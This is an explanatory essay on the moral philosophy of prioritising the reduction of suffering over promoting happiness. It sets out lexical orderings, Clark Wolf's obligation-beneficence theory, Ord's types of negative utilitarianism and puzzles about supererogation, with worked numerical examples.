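# The Duty to Reduce Suffering before Promoting Happiness

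## Duties, good outcomes and lexical order

Some consequentialist philosophers hold that people have a duty to reduce suffering and that no amount of happiness can override it. On their view, making contented people happier is good but optional. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, traces the idea mainly to Karl Popper, who suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering". Popper meant this as one principle of public policy among several. In 1958, R. N. Smart named the proposal "negative utilitarianism" and attacked it. The name now covers views on which suffering counts for more than happiness, or is all that counts, in deciding what is right. Clark Wolf took Popper's remarks in another direction in a theory he first published in 1997 and restated in *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?* (2004).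 He treats relieving misery as a matter of obligation and promoting happiness as a matter of beneficence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences, and not, for instance, on an earlier promise. Proponents of classical utilitarianism, the standard case, add that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, that pain is the only thing bad in itself, and that the right act is the one with the greatest total of good minus bad. Wolf uses the word more broadly. He calls a theory consequentialist if it holds that consequences matter morally at all, and "pure" only if it holds that nothing else does. An "impure" consequentialist can also give weight to honesty, loyalty or rights.

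A consequentialist theory has two parts that are easily confused. The first, called an axiology, ranks outcomes from better to worse. The second is a rule that uses this ranking to determine which acts are obligatory, permissible or wrong. Classical utilitarians use a maximizing rule, which requires an agent to choose an act whose outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Satisficing consequentialists can accept the same ranking but require only an outcome that is good enough. Scalar consequentialists use the ranking alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of their position, giving $1,000 to charity is better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000, and there may be no further fact about which gift is the right one. A complete ranking of outcomes therefore does not by itself determine what anyone is obliged to do.

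### Two numbers for each outcome

S is the total suffering in an outcome, and H is the total happiness. Both start at zero and include everyone the choice affects. We can leave open what suffering and happiness consist of, much as Wolf does when he uses the pairs "well-being and ill-being", "happiness and misery" and "bliss and suffering" interchangeably.

A classical utilitarian ranks outcomes by H − S. Someone who thinks that suffering matters more, but only by some finite factor k, ranks them by H − kS, where k is greater than 1. The lexical rule has a different form:

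Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 if S₁ < S₂, or if S₁ = S₂ and H₁ > H₂.

The word "lexical" is short for "lexicographical" and refers to the order of words in a dictionary. "Azure" comes before "baby" because "a" comes before "b", and the "z" makes no difference. One consideration has lexical priority over another if it always takes precedence, however much of the other is at stake. John Rawls (1999) popularized the term in moral philosophy with *A Theory of Justice*. He placed a principle of equal liberty lexically before the principle that governs economic and social inequalities, so that no economic gain could justify a loss of equal liberty. This appealed to Rawls because nobody then has to balance the two principles.

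Fabian Fricke's *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* (2002), a German survey of negative utilitarian theories, compares three possible worlds with the same two inhabitants. The table gives the two people's combined totals, with 4 as an example of a finite weight.

| World | S | H | H − S | H − 4S | Place in the lexical order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 6 | 5 | −1 | −19 | best |
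| w2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | −21 | worst |
| w3 | 7 | 8 | 1 | −20 | middle |

Subtracting suffering from happiness makes w3 the best world and w1 the worst. The lexical rule ranks w1 first because it contains one unit less of suffering than w2 or w3. It uses happiness only to rank w2 against w3, which contain equal suffering. Happiness can therefore count even when suffering is above zero, as long as the worlds being compared contain the same amount of it.

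A weight of 4 also produces the lexical order, but a small change in the amounts can end the agreement. If the happiness in w3 rises from 8 to 10, its weighted score becomes −18, which beats the −19 of w1. The lexical order would stay the same even if the happiness in w3 rose to a million. More generally, for any finite weight k, an outcome with d more units of suffering than another is better on the weighted ranking if its surplus of happiness is greater than k × d, but no surplus makes it better on the lexical ranking.

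Under special conditions, giving suffering a large enough finite weight ranks outcomes in the same order as lexical priority. If total happiness cannot exceed a ceiling M, and any two different amounts of suffering differ by at least d, then any weight above M/d reproduces the lexical ranking. If happiness has no ceiling, or differences in suffering can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight does. This is why cases where the two rankings differ tend to involve enormous amounts of happiness or very small amounts of suffering.

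The rankings also require different measurements. Applying H − S or H − kS requires a common unit, so that an amount of happiness can be said to equal an amount of suffering. The lexical rule requires only knowing which outcome contains more suffering and, if they tie, which contains more happiness, so it needs no common unit.

In the lexical rule above, S is the total suffering, before happiness cancels any of it within a life. It doesn't show how the suffering is distributed, so seven units could be one person's agony or many people's mild headaches. Fricke devised the three worlds partly to illustrate another way of counting, in which each person's happiness first cancels their own suffering and only the remainder counts. By that method w2 is best, because the inhabitant who suffers one more unit there than in w1 also gains two units of happiness, and so is better off on balance.

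### Three readings of "priority"

The claim that suffering comes first can be about outcomes or about duties, and the claim about duties has more than one version.

The rule just given, the lexical ranking of outcomes, determines which outcome is better, but by itself it implies nothing about what anyone must do.

Under a lexical ranking of duties, people have a duty to reduce suffering and a duty to promote happiness, and the duty to reduce suffering always takes priority. Fricke describes an agent who must first minimize suffering and then, if several options minimize it equally, choose the one with the most happiness.

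On the obligation-beneficence split, the only duty of this kind is to reduce suffering. Promoting happiness is good and praiseworthy but never obligatory, which makes it supererogatory. An act is supererogatory if it is morally better than some other permissible act but no duty requires it. The usual example is the soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the people around him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) takes this example from J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes".

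A dentist who also plays the piano has one free afternoon. She can treat a stranger's toothache or give a concert for a thousand contented people, none of whom will suffer if there is no concert. On all three readings, treating the toothache comes first. But if nobody has a toothache, and the choice is between the concert and an afternoon at home that would bring less happiness overall, the three readings have different implications.

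| Reading | When the two aims conflict | When no suffering is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical ranking of outcomes | The outcome with less suffering is better, whatever happiness it costs. | The outcome with more happiness is better. Whether anyone must bring it about is a separate matter. |
| Lexical ranking of duties | The agent must reduce suffering. | The agent must promote happiness. |
| Obligation-beneficence split | The agent must reduce suffering. | Promoting happiness is better, but the agent may decline. |

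"No suffering is at stake" means that all the available acts lead to the same S. There may still be a lot of suffering that the agent cannot affect.

All three readings forbid causing suffering to create happiness, as a move from w1 to w3 would do. On the lexical ranking of outcomes, the move makes the world worse, so an agent who must bring about the best outcome may not make it. On the lexical ranking of duties, it breaches the overriding duty. On the obligation-beneficence split, it sacrifices something obligatory for something optional, and holders of that view do not accept the optional good as an excuse.

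Only the split leaves the dentist free to stay at home. She must give the concert if we accept the lexical ranking of duties, or if we combine the lexical ranking of outcomes with the usual consequentialist rule of maximizing the good. These two positions have the same implications for every choice, because "do what is best" and "reduce suffering, then promote happiness" pick out the same acts when "best" is defined lexically. But someone can accept the lexical ranking of outcomes without the maximizing rule, holding that w3 is better than w2 while denying that anyone has a duty to choose it. Wolf accepts both the lexical ranking of outcomes and the split, but adds that the obligation to reduce misery is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless a competing moral consideration defeats it.

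The choice between the two views of duty depends largely on what someone dislikes in classical utilitarianism. Fricke suggests that the lexical ranking of duties will suit consequentialists who see nothing wrong with a demand to maximize other people's happiness, but who object to making one person suffer so that another can be happier. The split suits people who think classical utilitarians ask too much of the agent and who want a theory closer to common sense. He adds a third option, on which promoting happiness is morally neutral, neither obligatory nor praiseworthy. That may appeal to consequentialists who want a theory with few demands and only one value, and who find the idea of supererogation suspect.

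Rawls points out that the later principles in a lexical order never come into play unless the earlier ones set definite requirements that people can fulfil. This helps to explain why reducing suffering, rather than promoting happiness, is the natural candidate for first place. Wolf calls the demand to reduce ill-being "satiable" because nothing more would be due if no ill-being were left, whereas the demand to promote well-being is insatiable because there could always be more. In a world without misery, then, people who accepted the lexical ranking of duties would still have an endless duty to promote well-being, while people who accepted the split would have done all that these aims oblige them to do.

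### Four types of negative utilitarianism

Most of the literature discusses rankings of outcomes rather than duties. The most convenient overview is by Ord, who classifies the positions in order to argue against all of them. He treats negative utilitarians as maximizing consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome. They differ from one another only in how they rank outcomes.

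Absolute negative utilitarians rank outcomes by suffering (S) alone, so they consider w2 and w3 equally good. Lexical negative utilitarians use the lexical rule, so they value happiness but hold that no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. On the lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some degree or amount. Ord thinks David Pearce, who advocates abolishing suffering through biotechnology, holds a view of this type, since Pearce denies that any amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Weak negative utilitarians give suffering extra weight but set no absolute limit on the suffering that happiness can outweigh. They may use a fixed weight, as in H − kS, or a more complicated function in which the happiness needed to outweigh each unit of suffering rises as the suffering gets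 worse.

Ord distinguishes these four from a position that resembles them only in practice. A classical utilitarian may rank outcomes by H − S and spend nearly all her effort on relieving suffering because she believes this usually does more good than trying to make people happier. Fricke calls this a practical priority of reducing suffering and also places it within classical utilitarianism.

Other authors classify these views differently, particularly in how they use the word "weak". Gustaf Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, divide negativism into strong and weak forms and count both lexical and weighted views as weak. Simon Knutsson (2019) also calls a view weak if it gives some weight to happiness and more to suffering. By that usage Ord's lexical type is weak, although it never lets happiness outweigh any suffering. Matti Häyry (2023),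 in *Exit Duty Generator*, uses "strict" for theories that assign no moral relevance to positive values, which is Ord's absolute type. Wolf defines negative utilitarianism as a principle about acts rather than outcomes, on which actions are presumptively obligatory to the extent that they mitigate ill-being.

In Ord's classification, the lexical ranking of duties resembles lexical negative utilitarianism and gives the same verdicts on acts. The obligation-beneficence split is harder to place. People who accept it can rank outcomes exactly as lexical negative utilitarians do, but their view of duty is closer to absolute negative utilitarianism, because they hold that only suffering gives rise to a duty. Suppose an agent can bring about either w2 or w3, which contain equal suffering, but w3 contains more happiness. An absolute negative utilitarian considers them equally good, and a lexical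 negative utilitarian must choose w3. Someone who accepts the split may choose either, but does better to choose w3.

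## Six billion in misery: Clark Wolf's theory of obligation

Wolf imagines a choice between two policies in a world where six billion people are miserable and destitute through no fault of their own. Policy A would give all of them good lives, with enough to live on and the chance to pursue worthwhile projects. Policy B would leave them in misery but cause a population explosion, and the many new people would be blissfully happy. Wolf stipulates that there are no other options, that the descriptions cover everyone who will ever exist, and that the choice has no other morally relevant effects. So if B is chosen, no one will help the miserable people later, including the new people.

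Wolf gives no figures, but hypothetical ones make the conflict easier to see. Suppose a life scores above zero if it is good for the person living it and below zero if it is bad. Each miserable person starts at −10.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| The six billion | rise to +50 | stay at −10 |
| New people | none | 20 billion at +80 |
| Total well-being | 300 billion | 1,540 billion |
| Average well-being | 50 | about 59 |
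| Total of the scores below zero | 0 | −60 billion |

Policy B has the higher total and average, but Policy A comes first on the lexical ranking of outcomes because nobody is miserable under A, while six billion people are miserable under B.

Giving misery extra weight does not guarantee that A wins. If each unit of misery counts 20 times, B still wins by 400 billion to 300 billion. If it counts 22 times, B drops to 280 billion and A wins, but adding another 20 billion happy people to B puts it far ahead again. Discounting the new people's happiness doesn't guarantee that A wins either. If their happiness counts for a quarter of its normal weight, it is worth 400 billion, and B wins by 340 billion to 300 billion. Wolf makes this point about several theories, including one by the economist Partha Dasgupta that gives less weight to the well-being of merely possible people.

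Wolf, like many people, feels strongly that choosing B would be a moral mistake. Under B, six billion people go on suffering, and other people's bliss does not help them. Wolf finds the same thought in Charles Dickens's novel *Hard Times*, where the schoolgirl Sissy Jupe says that starving must be just as hard whether the people who aren't starving number a million or a million million. Her name appears in the title of his 1997 paper, "Person-Affecting Utilitarianism and Population Policy; or, Sissy Jupe's Theory of Social Choice".

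Wolf holds this conviction fixed and works out which theories are compatible with it. He does not offer it as a proof. He thinks intuitions are an unreliable guide to truth and that every theory about population size conflicts with some of them. He accepts that some readers will dislike the result enough to give up the conviction instead. It therefore matters how much of his theory follows from the conviction and how much he adds.

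### From compensation to the Misery Principle

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit claimed that a benefit to one person cannot compensate anyone else for a burden. He called this the Claim about Compensation and thought that we cannot deny it. Wolf replies that many people seem to deny it, though perhaps nobody does when the subject is literally compensation.

Compensating someone means giving her something that makes up for her loss, and a benefit to a stranger does not do that. But a utilitarian who prefers B can agree. Suppose a city demolishes a man's house to build a hospital. The patients' recoveries do not compensate him, which is why the city owes him money, but they may still be a good enough reason to build. Similarly, a utilitarian can accept that the happiness of 20 billion people does not compensate the six billion who are miserable, and still think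 that this happiness matters more than the misery.

Wolf needs something stronger, and he proposes the Misery Principle, a "cousin" of Parfit's claim for questions of social choice. Under this principle, if people are suffering or badly off and we could help them, we should improve their lives rather than bring happy people into the world as a counterbalance.

The Misery Principle follows from Parfit's claim only with a further premise, that if happiness cannot compensate the miserable, it cannot justify leaving them in misery either. Wolf supports this premise mostly by appealing to the judgment about A and B itself and to the repugnance many people feel at achieving the happiness of many through the misery of a few. His opponents reject the premise. Wolf says the Misery Principle excludes total and average utilitarianism and most of the other widely defended theories of population choice,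 including those of Henry Sidgwick, R. M. Hare, Kenneth Arrow and John Broome. He calls the list "daunting", but he would give up the principle only if he were forced to.

### Two scales instead of one

Wolf blames commensurabilism, his term for the assumption that well-being and ill-being can offset each other in a single total. To show its effect, he splits utilitarianism into two principles. The positive principle makes actions presumptively obligatory to the extent that they promote well-being, and the negative principle does the same for mitigating ill-being. John Stuart Mill combined the two when he defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Wolf objects that these are two separate commands and that Mill offered little help for cases in which they conflict.

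If misery and well-being are measured on a single scale, relieving misery is just one way of promoting well-being, so the two goals don't conflict. Raising someone from −10 to −4 adds six units, and so does raising someone from 50 to 56. The negative principle then looks redundant, and Wolf suspects this is why most utilitarians have given it so little attention.

Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, notes that Wolf's 1997 paper already combined the view that happiness can't cancel misery with the view that pleasure has intrinsic value. This separates Wolf from philosophers such as Epicurus and Arthur Schopenhauer, who, according to Vinding, locate the value of happiness chiefly in the absence of something bad. For Wolf, the 20 billion blissful lives in Policy B are good, but they can't make up for the misery of the other six billion.

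But we can't choose between the policies just by denying that the two share a single scale. Someone who thinks happiness and misery are incommensurable might conclude that neither A nor B is better, or might put happiness first. Wolf needs another argument to put misery first, and he takes it from Popper.

### Popper on urgency

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper started writing *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in New Zealand around the start of the Second World War, as part of what he called his "war effort" against totalitarianism. The book is mainly about politics, and Wolf notes that Popper was mostly sceptical of normative theory. But Popper's few remarks on utilitarianism contain most elements of Wolf's view.

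Popper thought that suffering and happiness differ in moral urgency. Human suffering, he wrote, "makes a direct moral appeal, namely, the appeal for help", but there is no similar appeal to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also criticized utilitarians for treating pain as negative pleasure on a continuous scale. In his view, pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially another person's pain. He proposed minimizing avoidable suffering and sharing unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a food shortage, as equally as possible.

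Wolf uses the urgency of suffering to explain blame. In his view, we make a moral mistake and deserve criticism if we don't help someone who is suffering when we could do so without sacrificing anything. He thinks benefiting someone who is well off is not urgent in this way. He also takes up Popper's rejection of a single scale for suffering and happiness, and Popper's admission that minimizing suffering is not the only fundamental principle of public policy.

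It is less clear how far the appeal to urgency supports Wolf's theory. In a critique of Ord's essay, Knutsson (2016) points out that the philosopher James Griffin, writing in 1979, thought Popper had "answered for the majority" on this subject. Griffin's own Weak Negative Doctrine holds that we are obliged both to eliminate suffering and to promote happiness, but that the obligation to promote happiness is slighter. This fits the observation about urgency quite well, because a slight obligation could also explain why a man who is doing well makes no comparable appeal. Wolf's theory adds that happiness creates no obligation at all and that no amount of it can outweigh misery. Popper did assert the second of these claims, but the difference in urgency does not establish it.

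His remark about equal shares raises another difficulty. Suppose a government can handle a food shortage in two ways. One leaves ten people with one unit of suffering each, and the other leaves one person with nine units. Minimizing total suffering favours the second plan, but sharing it equally favours the first. Wolf recognizes that a complete theory would have to settle such conflicts, but he leaves them open.

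### The two principles

Wolf's theory, which he describes as a first approximation, separates obligation from beneficence. The Negative Principle of Obligation reads: "Actions that reduce (or minimize) misery are *prima facie* obligatory." Under the Positive Principle of Beneficence, actions are good if they increase well-being, and better the more they increase it. People who fail to relieve misery may deserve a reprimand or even punishment, depending on the circumstances. People deserve praise for making the well-off happier, but they can't be blamed for declining to do so.

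Wolf had defended a related view in 1996, which he called "negative critical level utilitarianism". Knutsson quotes its central idea, that an aim to minimize suffering and deprivation should guide population choices. In 1997 Wolf called the pair of principles an "Impure Consequentialist Theory of Obligation". By 2004 he found that name unappealing and switched to "Popperian consequentialism", which he applies to a family of theories that order the two aims this way.

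Wolf argues that the principles match everyday judgments, for instance about favours to a well-off neighbour and whether anyone has a duty to have children. They also deal with the "utility monsters" that Robert Nozick imagined as a problem for utilitarians. These creatures get so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that a classical utilitarian would have to feed them first. Wolf thinks most of us would feel no guilt about helping people who are even moderately hungry instead.

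Wolf identifies three differences between a duty to minimize misery and a duty to maximize well-being. One is that only the duty to minimize misery is satiable, meaning that it can be fully met. He warns against making too much of this, because there is so much misery in the actual world that the duty, taken alone, would probably require us to keep making sacrifices until another one would cause more misery than it relieved. People who find classical utilitarianism too demanding would therefore find this duty little better.

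The two duties also have different implications for population size. A duty to maximize well-being requires us to create happy people whenever this raises the total, whereas a duty to minimize misery requires us to help miserable people but not to create happy ones. Wolf sums up the latter as a duty to make people happy (if they aren't) without a duty to make happy people, which is why he calls the negative principle "person affecting".

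Other authors use the label "person-affecting" more strictly than Wolf does. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, states the usual slogan that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Policy A passes this test because it is better than B for the six billion. But suppose one policy would lead to the birth of a person whose life scores −10, and another to the birth of a different person at −5. The second policy leads to less misery, so Wolf's negative principle favours it. Yet it is better for the person at −5 only if existing in misery can be better than never existing, and better for the person at −10 only if never existing can be better for someone than existing. So Wolf's principle can favour an outcome that doesn't straightforwardly meet the stricter test.

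His last contrast concerns who gets help when resources are limited. Suppose a grant could raise a miserable person from −10 to −4, or raise a well-off person from 50 to 70. Someone who must maximize well-being would give it to the well-off person, who gains 20 units instead of six, while someone who must minimize misery would give it to the miserable person, no matter how much more the well-off person would gain.

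### What "impure" allows

Wolf holds that the duty to relieve misery is only prima facie and that considerations other than consequences can defeat it. He describes a range of theories that give these considerations different weight. In the least impure theory, they only break ties. If a father can save either his drowning daughter or a drowning stranger, and the consequences would be equally good, he may save his daughter without tossing a coin. A more impure theory permits him to feed and clothe his children while people elsewhere are starving, or gives him a reason not to lie even when a lie would have better consequences. The most impure theories include categorical requirements that sometimes override consequences altogether.

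Wolf thinks the burden of proof is on pure consequentialists to explain why loyalty and honesty should have no moral weight of their own, and he doubts that anyone has done so. He concedes that happiness and misery are real, but says it doesn't follow that they take precedence over everything less tangible.

The theory's impurity also protects it from a famous objection. Killing people prevents them from suffering, so someone whose only aim was to minimize suffering could have no moral preference for helping the miserable over exterminating them. Wolf considers this objection conclusive against pure negative utilitarianism. He and Popper can answer that the ordinary moral reasons against murder still hold. In his 1996 paper, Wolf had suggested adding a theory of rights under which policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living.

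Wolf doesn't say where on the range his own theory belongs, so it is partly unclear how strong the duty is. Suppose a government could carry out Policy A only by lying to its citizens about what it would cost. The least impure kind of consequentialist would tell the lie, while someone who treats honesty as a categorical requirement would refuse, even though six billion people would remain in misery. Both could accept his two principles, and both would deny that the happiness of the 20 billion could excuse choosing B.

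### Existing people's happiness

The Misery Principle is about adding happy people to the world, while Wolf's theory also gives relief of misery priority over making existing people happier. A second hypothetical choice shows the difference. Six billion people live at −10, as before, but 20 billion others already exist and live at +20. Policy C would raise the six billion from −10 to +50, a gain of 360 billion. Policy D would leave them in misery and raise the others from +20 to +100, a gain of 1,600 billion. The same people exist under both policies.

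Wolf's principles require C. The Misery Principle doesn't apply, since D creates no one, so someone can accept that principle and still choose D. Imagine a utilitarian who adds up the gains and losses of everyone who will exist whatever we do. If a choice creates additional people, she counts their misery but not their happiness. In the original choice, she gives A a gain of 360 billion and B a gain of nothing, so she chooses A. Her reason is much the same as Wolf's, that creating happy people does not counterbalance misery. Between C and D, she chooses D. Her theory may have faults, but it shows that the conviction about A and B does not commit anyone to putting misery before the happiness of existing people.

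Wolf could appeal to the Claim about Compensation directly, because it isn't restricted to new people. The well-off people's gains under D do not compensate the miserable. But on its own, this argument would rule out too much. A doctor has one dose of painkiller and two patients, one in agony and the other with a headache. Relieving the agony does nothing to compensate the patient with the headache, but Popper, Wolf and nearly everyone else would want her to relieve it. So a benefit to one person can sometimes justify leaving another with a burden. To defend C over D, Wolf has to add that relief from suffering can justify this and happiness cannot, which is the asymmetry in dispute.

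Parfit's claim also covers only trade-offs between different people. Vinding cites Richard Ryder and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who hold that a person's pleasure can outweigh her own suffering but never anyone else's. Wolf's rejection of the single scale goes further, and he needs it if misery is to take priority within one life as well.

Direct judgments about existing people give the wider priority some support. Vinding describes torturers horrifically tormenting a victim in the Colosseum for a crowd's enjoyment. If enough pleasure could outweigh any suffering, a large enough crowd would justify the torture, and most people find that hard to accept. But the spectators enjoy cruelty, and the torturers inflict the suffering rather than merely fail to relieve it, so the case doesn't isolate the priority of misery.

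Arguing against Ryder in 2013, Leuven and Visak imagined a population in which nobody suffers and nobody is particularly happy. If one person endured mild, brief suffering, everyone else would gain a blissful life. They think it would be absurd to refuse this trade. Vinding replies that their description makes the original lives sound dreary, and that the case is much less persuasive if everyone starts out perfectly untroubled. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but I doubt it removes the difference between this case and the Colosseum.

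Judgments about existing people seem to depend on how bad the suffering is, and they support Wolf's priority on reducing suffering much better for misery than for mild discomfort.

### From duties to a ranking of outcomes

Wolf's two principles are about actions, but he also ranks outcomes. He imagines a Popperian consequentialist called Karl, who ranks outcomes lexically, first by ill-being and only then by well-being. Wolf says we are committed to the first step unless we reject the Misery Principle.

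The principles of duty do not require that step. Someone could coherently rank outcomes by subtracting misery from happiness, conclude that B leads to the better outcome, and still hold that we are obliged to choose A. Many people think that we should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would have slightly better results, and Wolf's impure consequentialism allows such duties. The duty to relieve misery could be one of them.

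Wolf does have reasons to want the ranking. On its own, the Positive Principle of Beneficence makes an action better the more well-being it produces, so B would seem to be a better action than A, even though B is wrong. The lexical ranking removes this awkward result by making A's outcome better. It also applies when nobody has a choice. If chance alone decided whether the world turned out like A or B, the two principles would give an onlooker no guidance about which to hope for. Wolf clearly thinks she should hope for A, since he writes that a world where everyone is well off is surely better than one with unrelieved misery.

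But ranking A above B does not require ranking all outcomes lexically. The utilitarian who chose A and then D also ranks A above B, and she lets the happiness of existing people outweigh misery. Someone who holds the lexical threshold view can also rank A above B, if the misery of the six billion is severe enough, and still let happiness outweigh a headache. Karl cannot let happiness outweigh even a headache, because he puts avoiding any increase in ill-being ahead of any amount of well-being. Wolf acknowledges that Stuart Rachels finds this counterintuitive, and answers that there are intuitions on both sides and that he holds the Misery Principle constant in his argument. However, the Misery Principle settles only cases like A and B. The rest of the ranking depends on Wolf's rejection of the single scale and on Popper's claim that pleasure cannot outweigh pain.

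### Agreement with lexical negative utilitarianism

Wolf and the lexical negative utilitarian rank outcomes by the same rule as far as well-being and ill-being are concerned. Both value happiness and prefer A to B and C to D. If no other moral consideration is at stake, both hold that we must choose A and C.

When the available options contain equal misery, lexical negative utilitarianism requires choosing the one with the most happiness, but Wolf's theory does not. When Karl reaches the outcomes with the least misery, Wolf does write that the second principle "instructs us to maximize well-being", which sounds like a duty. But his statement of the principle calls such actions only good, and he says explicitly that they are not obligatory, so reading the principle as imposing no duty fits his theory better.

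They also disagree about what can defeat the duty to relieve misery. The lexical negative utilitarian, as Ord describes him, looks only at outcomes, so murder or deceit can count against a policy only through their effects. Wolf lets murder and deceit count directly. He also allows that outcomes may have value apart from anyone's well-being, for example because they give people opportunities for nobility and virtue. His lexical ranking therefore ranks outcomes in only one respect, and a Popperian could judge an outcome with slightly more misery to be better all things considered.

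Finally, Wolf's theory may differ from the lexical rule applied to total suffering, depending on what he means by ill-being. He deliberately avoids defining it, but he often writes about people who are "badly off" or whose lives are bad, as if he were counting whole lives. The hypothetical scores for A and B also use one number for each life. On this reading, a toothache in an otherwise happy life might add no ill-being, and Wolf's theory would then not put curing it ahead of everyone else's happiness, whereas the lexical rule would. But elsewhere Wolf treats ill-being, misery and suffering as interchangeable, and Popper's remarks are about pain, which includes toothaches.

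## The well-off neighbour: promoting happiness as more than duty requires

Wolf observes that you would not deserve a reprimand for spending the evening at home with a novel when you could have prepared a surprise to delight a neighbour whose life is already going well. If you had prepared the surprise, though, you could have expected some thanks. He takes these everyday judgments to support his theory, which holds that promoting happiness is good but never obligatory.

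The judgment also fits a more familiar explanation that doesn't depend on the difference between happiness and suffering. Preparing the surprise would have taken up your evening, and on a widely held account of supererogation, this sacrifice makes the favour optional. Dorsey (2013), in *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It*, illustrates the account with Urmson's soldier, who throws himself on a grenade, and quotes Rawls's remark that such acts would normally be duties "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". If the soldier could save his comrades by kicking the grenade into an empty trench, at no risk to himself, he would have to do it.

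If sacrifice explains why you have no duty to delight your neighbour, you would have that duty whenever the sacrifice was small enough. Wolf's explanation rules out the duty however small the sacrifice, because delight is the wrong kind of good to create one.

Suppose the evening with the novel is worth 5 units of happiness to you. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has proposed that people may give their own good more weight than other people's, up to some limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* uses a factor of ten as an example. With that factor, you may stay at home if the surprise would bring your neighbour 20 units of happiness, but not if it would bring her 60. On Wolf's explanation, you may stay at home even if it would bring her a million. Wolf's example involves a modest benefit and a modest sacrifice, so we can't use it to decide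 which explanation is right.

### Three cases that separate the explanations

Suppose you could give a contented stranger ten years of extra joy by pressing a button, with no effort and no other effects. On the cost explanation, you must press it, because doing so requires no sacrifice. On Wolf's explanation, it would be better to press it, but you don't have to.

Another stranger faces years of agony, which you can prevent only by giving up the use of both your hands. On the cost explanation, this is probably too much to demand. Wolf's explanation of why some good acts are optional doesn't cover this case, because the benefit is relief from misery. His negative principle makes the sacrifice prima facie obligatory as long as you would suffer less than the stranger.

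Finally, suppose you could make your neighbour either of two gifts, each of which would take you a month of weekends. One would give her a day of joy and the other a hundred days. On the cost explanation, you needn't make either, but it would be wrong to make the lesser gift, because the better one would take no more of your time. On Wolf's explanation, you may make either gift or neither.

| Case | Cost explanation | Wolf's explanation |
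|---|---|---|
| Costless button for a contented stranger | You must press it. | You may leave it alone. |
| Costly rescue from agony | You may refuse if the cost is high enough. | You must help, unless something else defeats the duty. |
| Two equally costly gifts | You may make neither, but not the lesser one. | You may make either or neither. |

Many people will find Wolf's verdict on the button hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for satisficing consequentialists, who can permit someone not to push a button that would improve an already good enough situation. The objection is that there is no positive reason not to push it. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, whose view Dorsey discusses, think that some kind acts, such as taking a stranger on a fun outing, would be optional even if they involved no sacrifice. But it is hard to imagine an outing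 that doesn't take up an afternoon, so a button is a better test.

Wolf's best defence may be that an act can deserve criticism without being wrong. Someone who doesn't bother to press the button is ungenerous, but the stranger still has a good life, and it is not obvious that he has a complaint. If pressing it would have ended his agony, he would have a very serious complaint. Our reactions to the two cases do differ, but we would also expect this if there were a duty in both and the duty to promote happiness were merely much weaker.

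The soldier's rescue is harder for Wolf, because it resembles the standard example of supererogation. By preventing terrible wounds to his comrades, the soldier relieves (or at least averts) misery. If nothing else counted, Wolf's negative principle would make the soldier's heroism a duty. Wolf can avoid this result, since he allows other moral considerations to override the duty, and he most clearly blames people who could have helped "costlessly". But once he lets the agent's sacrifice count, he has accepted that sacrifice explains why some acts go beyond duty, and that explanation already covers his example of the neighbour.

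The two gifts have the same structure as a case by the philosopher Joe Horton, which Pummer (2019) calls Armsgiving in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one child, or sacrifice your arms to save both. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice, but wrong to save only one child, because the same sacrifice would save both. Horton points out that these judgments seem to imply that you ought to save neither child rather than only one. This is the All or Nothing Problem, since surely morality should not discourage someone from saving a child.

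Pummer replies that a wrong act can be permissible given that the agent won't do something better. If you aren't going to save both children, you may save one. Similarly, someone who won't make the greater gift may still make the lesser one, although choosing it is wrong while the greater one is available.

On Wolf's explanation, the gifts raise no such problem because giving the lesser one was never wrong. This implies that you may deprive your neighbour of 99 days of joy for no reason, which is much easier to accept than letting a child die for no reason. Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, describes a choice between two equally expensive birthday presents, one of which would give a friend 25 more units of pleasure. Picking the other present seems thoughtless, or perhaps spiteful, but "wrong" is a strong word for it. The gifts therefore give only weak support to the cost explanation.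 But Wolf does face Horton's problem if he lets cost defeat the duty to relieve misery, because the same problem arises when we replace the children with two patients in agony.

### If an act is best, why isn't it a duty?

The button is an especially pure example of the paradox of supererogation. James Dreier, whom Dorsey quotes, points out that if a supererogatory act is better, there is a moral reason to do it and usually no moral reason to refrain, so it is hard to see how refraining could be permissible. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz (2021) traces the puzzle to the attractive principle that an act is obligatory if there is more reason to choose it than to choose any alternative.

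Some philosophers accept that principle's consequence. *Must We Be Perfect?* (2021), for example, defends moral perfectionism, the view that the best possible act is always obligatory and nothing is supererogatory. The argument does not depend on consequentialism or any other moral theory. Combined with the lexical ranking of outcomes, moral perfectionism implies that you must press the button.

Most attempts to save supererogation add a second factor that can make a less good act permissible. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Portmore adds non-moral reasons. He holds that an act is permissible unless some alternative is better supported both by the agent's moral reasons and by all her reasons together. You have more moral reason to prepare the surprise for your neighbour. But if your interest in a quiet evening is strong enough, you don't have more reason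 overall to prepare it, so you may stay at home.

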